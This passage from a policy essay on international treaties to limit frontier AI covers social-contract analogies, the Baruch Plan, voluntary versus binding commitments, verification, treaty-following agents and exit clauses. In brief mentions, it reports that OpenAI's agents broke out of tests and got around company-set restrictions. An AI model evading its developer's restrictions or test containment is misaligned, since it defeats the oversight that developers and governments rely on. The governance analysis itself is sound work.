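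The lack of equality is a bigger problem for the analogy. Hobbes's individuals are equal because each can kill and be killed, but frontier AI can endanger a state that has no power to endanger others with it. A mistake in California or Beijing could kill everyone in Zambia, while Zambia cannot threaten the United States or China with AI. Fear might therefore bring those two countries to an agreement, but it gives them no reason to offer Zambia a say in it. Kant's duty does give them a reason, because it depends on whom they endanger.

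Suganami treats the analogy as a presumption that has to be tested for each institution. His book *The Domestic Analogy and World Order Proposals* (1989) describes reformers who used it to propose very different institutions, from courts to a complete world state. Beitz and Bull may be right that states do not need a world police force, but states might still need inspectors.

Grewal suggests another reason Hobbes wanted no world sovereign. Hobbes expected a well-ordered state to calm its citizens' passions, so that a world of such states would be peaceful. Kant similarly hoped that republics would avoid war, because the citizens who decide on it also have to pay for it and fight in it. If Hobbes and Kant were right, better government at home would make an authority above states unnecessary.

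*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts domestic government first, though for more practical reasons. It argues that American efforts are best focused at home, and that methods that work there would leave the country better placed to take any later chance for international cooperation. This is sensible, but good government mainly removes the wish to attack others, and a peaceful, well-run country could still lose control of an AI system by accident.

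### Weapons that no state can keep out

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney explains why states once managed without a common authority and why that may have changed. He argues that the need for government depends on how easily people can destroy each other, which depends on weapons and geography. In Hobbes's day a neighbour could kill you overnight, but a king usually needed months to conquer another kingdom. A nuclear missile can cross an ocean in half an hour. Deudney concludes that states are now about as exposed to each other as individuals were in Hobbes's state of nature.

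Like Locke, Deudney sees both anarchy and an unchecked ruler as dangers, so instead of a ruler he looks for arrangements in which the members restrain each other, which he calls negarchies. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, when the states shared a constitution but kept their own militias, and the federal army was tiny. Nuclear arms control can work similarly. Each side accepts limits and inspections that make a surprise attack harder, without either ruling the other.

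The American union protected slavery, and after some seventy years it collapsed into a war that killed more than 600,000 people. But it still shows that a common authority can be real and useful without a monopoly on force.

Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, went further in a 2003 article, *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. He argued that weapons will keep making anarchy more dangerous, and that people and states will keep struggling for recognition as equals. In his view, only a world state with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence could settle that struggle, though it might leave most government to its members. He guessed that a world state could take a century or two to emerge.

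Even if Wendt is right that anarchy must end in a world state, governments have to decide about AI much sooner than that. His earlier book, *Social Theory of International Politics*, also gives a reason to doubt the claim. It argues that states without a common ruler may see each other as enemies, rivals or friends, and that a common fate is one thing that can change this. A shared danger of extinction could do that, if governments believed in it.

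### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to future technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be an invention that destroys civilisation by default. He counts the death of at least 15% of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people, as destruction.

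Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually produce a black ball, a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so much that almost any weapon would be used by somebody. He does not claim to have proved this.

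What people would have to do about a black ball depends on how it does its damage:

| Kind of danger | Bostrom's sort of example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause a catastrophe | A nuclear bomb made from cheap, common materials | Policing that can stop individuals beforehand |
| Powerful states are tempted to cause one | A weapon that rewards whoever strikes first | A way for states to restrain each other |
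| Many actors each add to the damage | Much worse global warming | Common rules that make restraint worthwhile |
| People cause one without realising it | An experiment with a hidden danger | Careful investigation before going ahead |

Frontier AI creates both a temptation to strike first and a risk of a disastrous mistake. As long as it needs enormous data centres, an agreement between states could address both. That might change if training needed far less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over eight years. A cluster small enough to escape registration under the draft by Scher and colleagues could then train it.

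Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or whether such a system would be dangerous. If the trend did last and the system were dangerous, Hobbes's equality would return, and small groups as well as states could threaten everybody. Governments would then have to police their own residents much more closely. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. A treaty that controls data centres now could give researchers time to find safeguards before closer policing becomes necessary.

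### How states really began

Hobbes, Kant and Locke justify government as something people would have reason to agree to, but historically most people were never asked. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly compared the early states of Europe with protection rackets. Rulers needed money and soldiers to fight their rivals, so they built administrations that could extract both. They also charged their subjects for protection, often against dangers the rulers themselves had created. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, and few of the others disappeared by agreement.

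Philosophers can reply that the contract was meant as a test of which authority people have reason to accept, not as history. Hobbes knew about conquest. Grewal explains that Hobbes distinguished a "commonwealth by institution", which equals create by agreement, from one that a master acquires by force.

Tilly's account counts more heavily against the hope that insecure states will agree to create a common authority. Going by European history, a world authority over AI is more likely to come from one country's victory than from negotiation. The race to superintelligence might end that way if the winner could disarm everyone else and stop any new project. The result would be a world government by acquisition, which would end the rivalry between AI projects by creating the ruler Locke warned about.

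Tilly's history is also hopeful in one respect: rulers who needed taxes often had to bargain for them, and some of their concessions grew into rights and parliaments. Countries that supply something essential to AI could bargain in a similar way. The Netherlands, as the home of ASML, could demand a say in return for its cooperation, but Zambia has much less to offer.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the closest governments have come to founding a common authority over a dangerous technology. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March that year. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main author, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. According to an encyclopedia article, *Baruch Plan*, the report proposed having one international body own the technology and develop it for peaceful use, rather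 than outlawing nuclear weapons.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with control over uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. The authority would manage every plant that produced dangerous quantities of bomb material, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and other less dangerous projects under licence.

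Ownership was partly a way to simplify inspection. If only the Authority could run a dangerous plant, inspectors could treat any other such plant as a violation without working out what it was for. Scher and colleagues use the same idea when they forbid large clusters of AI chips outside monitored sites. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research so it could recognise misuse. AI auditors need expertise too, but an international body that led the world in AI could become dangerously powerful.

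Baruch added strict penalties, which the Security Council's permanent members could not block because, he insisted, "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He also argued that there would be no time for long debates. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. A state that stole a finished AI model could start using it much sooner.

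Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing bombs within three months. He rejected the American plan in a closed meeting on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, emphasises that the new authority would decide by majority vote and that the United States had the majority.

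| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal | Scher and colleagues on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the dangerous work | Only the international Authority | Nobody may make bombs, but states keep their own plants | Nobody may train most kinds of AI above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who enforces the rules at first | The Authority, with inspectors | Each government at home | Governments, with American and Chinese inspectors |
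| Who can block a decision | No state, when the issue is punishment | Any permanent member of the Security Council | The United States or China |
| Who gives something up first | Other states accept controls before the United States scraps its bombs | The United States scraps its bombs before international controls are in place | All parties register and move their chips within the same 120 days |

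At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, but it could not work without Soviet consent and never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviets had some reason to think so, because if the plan collapsed halfway, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb, while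 Soviet scientists would have stopped before finding out.

Stalin might also have rejected any terms. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collects Soviet documents which show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. So fairer terms alone probably would not have saved the plan, although the American terms made it easy to refuse.

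Later events support Hobbes's emphasis on equality. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. In 1946, by contrast, only one country had the bomb. Hatz reports that they consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them.

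AI could make rivals equally vulnerable sooner than nuclear weapons did. An American atomic bomb mainly endangered other countries, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would also endanger the country that built it. The United States and China could share that danger even while one was well ahead. But their leaders would have to be persuaded that the danger was real, whereas Stalin knew after Hiroshima that atomic bombs worked.

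### World government, limited authority or a duty to negotiate

Proposals for AI have revived some of these ideas. Hatz describes work by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) that returns to the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, while acknowledging that it would greatly reduce sovereignty and has no modern precedent. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that do not take part. Elias Carayannis and John Draper, who fear that a superintelligence could emerge in a world where war is still normal, propose a universal peace treaty.

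Baruch told the commission that a country giving up a "winning weapon" would want protection against germ weapons, gas and perhaps war itself. If each guarantee requires another, an authority over one technology could grow into a world government.

In practice, governments have usually stopped well short of that. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear tests and missiles while they remained enemies and armed opposite sides in other countries' wars. Plans for a common force have not lasted. In 1944 the American Society of International Law discussed an international air force that could act quickly against aggression. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts that enthusiasm for the idea had waned by the Dumbarton Oaks conference a few months later, where the leading Allies planned the United Nations.

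The domestic analogy gives little support for a world government. States are much less helpless than Hobbes's individuals in most matters, and a government strong enough to overpower every state would itself be a danger.

The analogy better supports an authority with one limited task, especially between the United States and China. Each could be destroyed by the other's mistake, and neither can take the other's word about what its laboratories are doing. They mostly lack Locke's impartial judge, who could establish whether a training run is within agreed limits. Hobbes would object that a judge who can't enforce rulings is useless. But unlike Hobbes's subjects, states can still retaliate themselves. If inspectors discover cheating early enough, the other side can resume its own work.

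Most states cannot bargain their way into such a treaty, because the leading powers have little to fear from them. For Zambia, for example, the analogy with founding a state is useful mainly in Kant's version, in which those who endanger others must join them under a common law, whether or not they gain by it. This supports a duty to seek an agreement that covers everyone at risk. But if two other governments could rewrite the rules on their own, Zambia would still be subject to their private judgment, much as before.

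## Why the limits should be binding law, and for how long

A government that accepts limits on frontier AI might still prefer to promise them in a joint declaration, which leaders can sign quickly without a legislature's approval and later abandon without breaking the law. Supporters of a treaty have to show that making the limits legally binding is worth the extra difficulty.

### What legal form adds

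In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compare agreements by obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means the rules legally bind the parties. Precision is how clearly the rules state what each party must do. Delegation is how far the parties let someone else, such as a court or an inspectorate, interpret and apply the rules. Hard law ranks high on all three. Lawyers usually call an agreement soft only if it is not binding, but Abbott and Snidal also count a binding treaty as soft if its terms are vague or no outsider judges compliance.

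| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' Seoul commitments (2024) | None | Clear about procedure, but each company sets its own limits | None |
| Paris declaration (2026) | None | Low | None beyond national authorities |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding | Low | Regular meetings of the parties, but no court |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Binding | High | Inspectors and a technical body, under a council of states |

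A binding promise is more believable than a voluntary one, partly because it is harder to make. An American president who persuades two thirds of the senators to approve limits has used up political influence that a president who was bluffing would save. Breaking a binding promise also has worse consequences for the state that breaks it. The injured states may take countermeasures, which means suspending obligations of their own towards that state, but they have no such right when a state drops a voluntary commitment.

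Making the limits legally binding also helps within each country. A treaty binds states, but companies do most frontier development, so governments have to turn the treaty's terms into licences, inspection powers and fines. Officials and judges then apply those rules even after the ministers who negotiated the treaty have left office. A rule that depends on one leader's order can disappear much faster, as President Biden's executive order on AI did. But a treaty may not survive a change of government either, and the United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice.

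The damage to a state's reputation is harder to judge. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement whose parties cannot switch off each other's data centres, so the great powers comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A government close to a decisive advantage would be most tempted to cheat, and it might not care whether anyone trusted it again.

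### What the Paris signatories promised

Voluntary commitments have advantages when a technology changes this quickly. Governments can revise them without renegotiating a treaty. States that would never accept a legal duty may still sign them, and companies can sign too. Abbott and Snidal think soft law is often the better choice when states are unsure how burdensome an agreement will be, because they can learn from experience before binding themselves.

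The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 shows how quickly governments and companies can sign on. President Macron hosted a single meeting, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies that signed that day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The version that the Dutch government published the next morning, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither Japan nor the United Kingdom had signed the appeal led by Finland and Norway when it came out in September. However, the United States and China, the states that matter most, did not sign the Paris declaration, and nor did Google or Meta, although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris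 Call*, 2026).

Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share early warnings of serious incidents. Governments also promised whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise therefore applies at the stage when OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests, which rules about released products would not cover.

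The checks on these commitments are weak. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so each company can largely decide for itself when to do so. The signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so a developer in a country without any has nothing to comply with. The Élysée and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version leaves the word out. In any case, the signatories created no body to carry out verification and set no date for reporting progress.

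CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. Yet at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, the Paris signatories were still promising to work on evaluation methods.

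### What became of the Seoul commitments

Companies made a stronger promise in Seoul than in Paris. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) committed each company to decide which risks were intolerable and publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. If a model's risks could not be kept below the company's own thresholds, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

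Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the evaluation group METR, shows that only twelve of them had published such a framework by late 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also included the French company Mistral, which has since signed the Paris declaration.

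The frameworks that companies did publish are often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is hard for such a young industry, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as a pause, and several judged their own risks relative to their competitors'.

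Companies then began to weaken or drop their promises to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. One executive said it made little sense to keep unilateral promises if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was always weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if rivals did not match them. They think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own.

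This is good evidence for binding rules because it comes from companies that say they want to be careful. They describe the collective action problem almost exactly as game theorists do. According to the Future of Life Institute, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would support a pause if their competitors stopped too, and the companies' conditions include participation by the US and China and terms that everyone can verify. The companies have not said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. A treaty could settle those questions for all of them, which no single company can do.

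Leading AI developers have kept many of their voluntary promises, but other companies have done less well. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises made to the American government from 2023 onwards. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%.

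Voluntary frameworks also gave legislators something to copy. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, and a common minimum standard would prevent them from doing so.

Binding rules would not solve every problem the companies had. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the capability thresholds it set in advance were ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. If a treaty relied on the same tests, governments would argue over the same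 results with much more at stake. This is a reason to base limits on computing power, though it is a crude measure, or to require developers to prove that a model is safe when the tests are unclear.

### Whether treaties change what states do

All this assumes that states behave differently once a treaty binds them. The broadest review of the evidence, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, PNAS, 2022), casts doubt on this. It gathered 224 studies of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, shipping and the sea, security, and trade and finance, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

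In the other areas, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make a treaty more effective. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties tended to work more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes. A supporter of voluntary commitments could reply that a declaration can also create social pressure.

But the review compared treaties with having no treaty, so it does not show that declarations work any better. The average also covers very different kinds of treaty. When a government breaks a human rights treaty, it mostly harms its own people, and foreign governments have little to gain by punishing it. Breaking a trade treaty harms exporters abroad, whose governments can retaliate. An AI treaty between the United States and China would be like a trade treaty in that each side could respond to cheating by resuming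 its own work.

A treaty's success is also hard to measure, because states tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance often means only that a treaty requires little. The same problem arises with a legal duty that members of the International Monetary Fund can accept, not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the duty imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference came from which governments chose to accept it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar beforehand, and still found that the commitment had an effect.

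The same problem would make an AI treaty look more effective than it was. If 150 states without a frontier developer ratified a cap on training and kept to it, compliance would be nearly perfect and the danger would be unchanged. A treaty should be judged by whether it stops a state with a frontier developer from doing something it would otherwise have done. Given the evidence from Hoffman and colleagues, drafters should not expect to achieve that just by making the limits legally binding.

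### What others must be able to check

A promise gives little assurance if nobody can tell whether a state is keeping it. The Soviet biological weapons programme violated a binding treaty, and the legal obligation did not protect the states that complied. A government deciding whether to limit its own AI development could easily get more assurance from a voluntary pause with inspectors on site than from a treaty without them. But inspections usually need law, because a company has no duty to open its data centre to a foreign official unless its own government imposes one.

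Checking does not have to be perfect. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, aims to detect the diversion of enough material for a bomb, early enough for others to react. By the same standard, AI inspectors could miss a dozen stolen chips but would have to find a hidden cluster large enough for a forbidden training run. At full capacity, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a yearly visit would come far too late. The parties would need to know where each other's chips are before anyone starts a run, and whether the declared sites are doing permitted work. Under an audit treaty, they would also need to know that a developer told to pause had done so.

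An opinion article in UN Today from mid-2026 calls verification "close to impossible" because the technology is so hard to define, measure and monitor. The author wants the major powers to agree first on risk categories and incident reports. The objection is strongest against limits on what a model can do, since Anthropic found its own tests ambiguous, and weaker against limits on chips and buildings, which inspectors can count. If inspectors can't do even that reliably, a government that fears its rivals has little reason to sign an agreement, whatever its legal form.

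### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that AI could make some promises between states easier to trust. States would deploy agents that generally obey instructions but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. If two governments had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, an agent working for one government's armed forces would refuse an order to attack the other's grid.

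Governments resist inspections of how their armies use AI agents because inspectors will learn military secrets. Part of the proposal's appeal is that each side would have less need to watch the other's agents if it could be confident they would refuse forbidden orders. The paper also suggests that such agents could help states keep promises about sharing the benefits of AI, and could be less likely to exploit loopholes. Under the proposal, the deploying state would be legally responsible for what its agents do and could not shift the blame to them.

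The proposal depends on solving technical and legal problems that it describes as open. Foreign governments would still have to verify that a state was running only treaty-following agents. The proposal covers agents that states deploy, not those of private companies. It also assumes that developers can make an agent reliably refuse to violate a treaty, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents got around restrictions the company had set. For now, treaty-following agents could support an agreement on how states use AI, but they offer little help with a limit on development, where the worry is that the next system will not follow any rules.

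### How long the limits should last

Most people who want limits also want them to end at some point, because a safe superintelligence could be enormously useful. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, surveyed earlier agreements and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

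| Agreement | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years, with no reason required | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union cheated |
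| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, on nuclear weapons (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left twice |

(Finke gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but its article X requires three.)

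Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria. In order of importance, they are whether a condition tracks the real danger, whether it respects the parties' sovereignty, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. The criteria pull against each other:

- A fixed end date is perfectly clear, but it says nothing about whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race.
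- A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately. Governments might refuse to let it decide for them, especially if they were more or less cautious than its members.
- The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents. But safe behaviour under the limits is weak evidence about what would happen without them, and someone who wanted to prolong the limits could stage an incident.
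- The parties could wait until a joint international AI project exists. Any state whose participation was essential could then keep the limits in force by staying out.

Finke suggests imposing limits for five years and using that time to decide what would justify relaxing them. A new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or let the agreement end.

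This is a sensible way to get sceptical governments to sign, since none of them has to accept a permanent ban or know today what safe AI will look like. But if the parties disagree, a government that wants to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait. Seven years may also be too short, since the best wait in one version of Bostrom's model was about 11 years.

A treaty with no end date has the opposite problem, because a party that never wanted AI to advance could refuse every relaxation. The difference between the two kinds of treaty is smaller if states can withdraw, and no clause will hold the United States or China for decades against its will. But a state that wants to leave a treaty with no end date has to announce it and explain itself to the others, while a state that wants to be free of a fixed-term treaty can just let it expire. If the developers of a dangerous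 technology should have to show that it is safe, the limits should continue until the parties agree to relax them, with a review every few years so that the limits don't remain through neglect.

### When a party may leave

If the drafters leave gaps in the treaty, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary international law.

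Under article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under article 56, a state may leave a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give a year's notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's position was that North Korea could not leave unless every other party agreed.

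Article 62 lets a state end its obligations because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties had not foreseen the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the treaty still requires. Courts apply these conditions strictly. Hungary tried to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams across the Danube, arguing in part that scientists had learned more about the environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that such advances in knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

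Finke suggests that article 62 might apply if a non-party gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties in AI. That seems doubtful, because writers on AI treaties already foresee this possibility. A government that wants the option to leave in that situation should negotiate an explicit withdrawal clause.

Finke proposes a clause that lets a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began would be free to exceed the limit by the time the non-party could start training. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had a shorter notice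 period.

The calculation only works if the limit is high. Finke assumes a limit that takes roughly a whole American data centre to reach. The limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is 10²⁴ FLOP, which a non-party could reach with 1,000 chips installed in an existing building. Four months' notice would then hold the parties back long after the non-party had passed the limit, although a single run of that size would probably not put it ahead of them.

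A short notice period also lets a party prepare quietly for a large training run and give notice only when everything is ready, leaving the others four months to catch up. Finke recognises that an exit clause has drawbacks, and would leave it out if no non-party had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If the United States, China and the states that control the chip supply all joined, a longer notice period would be safer for all of them, perhaps with a faster procedure used only if a non-party made a breakthrough.

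### A framework first, or limits at once

Governments could also agree in stages. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine a framework convention on AI, a broad treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. States can join before they know what rules they want, but many framework conventions have turned out to be ineffective. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, with a wide scope but firm obligations from the start on the issues where states already agree.

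The ozone treaties are a widely admired model. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 that required no cuts in harmful chemicals, and added binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Climate negotiators also began with a framework convention, in 1992, but the first protocol with binding cuts did not enter into force until 2005. Thirteen years is a very long time in AI, so Finke would reverse the order, imposing limits first and then working out when to relax them.

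That order makes more sense if the danger is close, but it requires the United States and China to accept a hard limit now, and neither has shown any willingness to. If they won't, insisting on a limit first would leave the world with only non-binding declarations. The Paris signatories already agree in principle on outside evaluation, incident warnings and the ability to shut models down. A first treaty could make those duties binding, give inspectors a right of access and require the parties to negotiate limits by a fixed date. It would not restrict training runs at first, and it might never lead to a protocol that did. But it would create a legal duty to negotiate, which doesn't exist today, and inspectors would already be at work if the two governments changed their minds.

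The parties would also need a way to change a limit quickly, because better methods steadily weaken any fixed cap on computing power. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority of parties can tighten the controls on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratification. A similar rule would let an AI treaty keep pace with the technology, but it could also bind a state to a limit it had voted against.

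## Whether the terms are fair and legitimate

A treaty may bind voters to a previous government's promises even after they elect a new one. Even people who think the limits would make everyone safer may question what right foreign officials have to set them, and whether poorer countries would have to make sacrifices for other people's safety.

### Taking decisions away from voters

The American government has objected most strongly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to the UN's transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that a good future with AI depends on free citizens, prudent statesmen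 and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He also said that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest, and he dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation.

A month later, American diplomats told a UN committee that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty" (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). In the same speech, they called compliance with arms control agreements essential and urged all states to hold violators accountable. So the American government thinks sovereignty is compatible with binding limits on dangerous technology. It opposes such limits on AI because it thinks AI is not dangerous enough to need them, which is a disagreement about evidence more than about sovereignty.

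Trump's address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 fits this reading. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a long passage in which he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI but never mentions sovereignty. He says that whoever wins the AI race "wins", that the United States is well ahead of China, and that he will not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also says that the same people who were wrong about global warming now predict that AI will kill everyone, and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies can "rein things in" if anything goes wrong.

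The Justice Department can't help against a company in Beijing. But an administration that relies on the department does not oppose government control as such, and Trump's objection is to who exercises that control. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, the administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

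International lawyers have long answered the argument from sovereignty with a 1923 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice. Germany had refused in 1921 to let the steamer *Wimbledon* carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to foreign ships. The court ruled against Germany, holding that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but that the power to make such agreements is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty". By that reasoning, a president who signs a limit on AI is exercising American sovereignty.

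The case also shows a weakness in the reply, because Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of renewed war, so its consent was hardly free. Consent also covers only what a state agreed to, so the reply works well for a fixed limit that a legislature has read and approved, but much less well for the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China could later change the limit for everyone else.

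Voters might still object that a government can sign away choices that belong to them. In the United States, the treaty process gives them considerable protection. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the 17 least populous states elect that many with only about 7% of the population. Leaving a treaty is easier than joining one because, in practice, a president can withdraw without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

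The objection also assumes that voters control frontier AI now. In the 2025 debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council against ceding "our collective human and national sovereignty" to companies or their models. American voters can at least elect a Congress that regulates those companies, but Zambian voters have no such power and would gain some from any treaty that gave Zambia a vote.

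### What opinion polls show about consent

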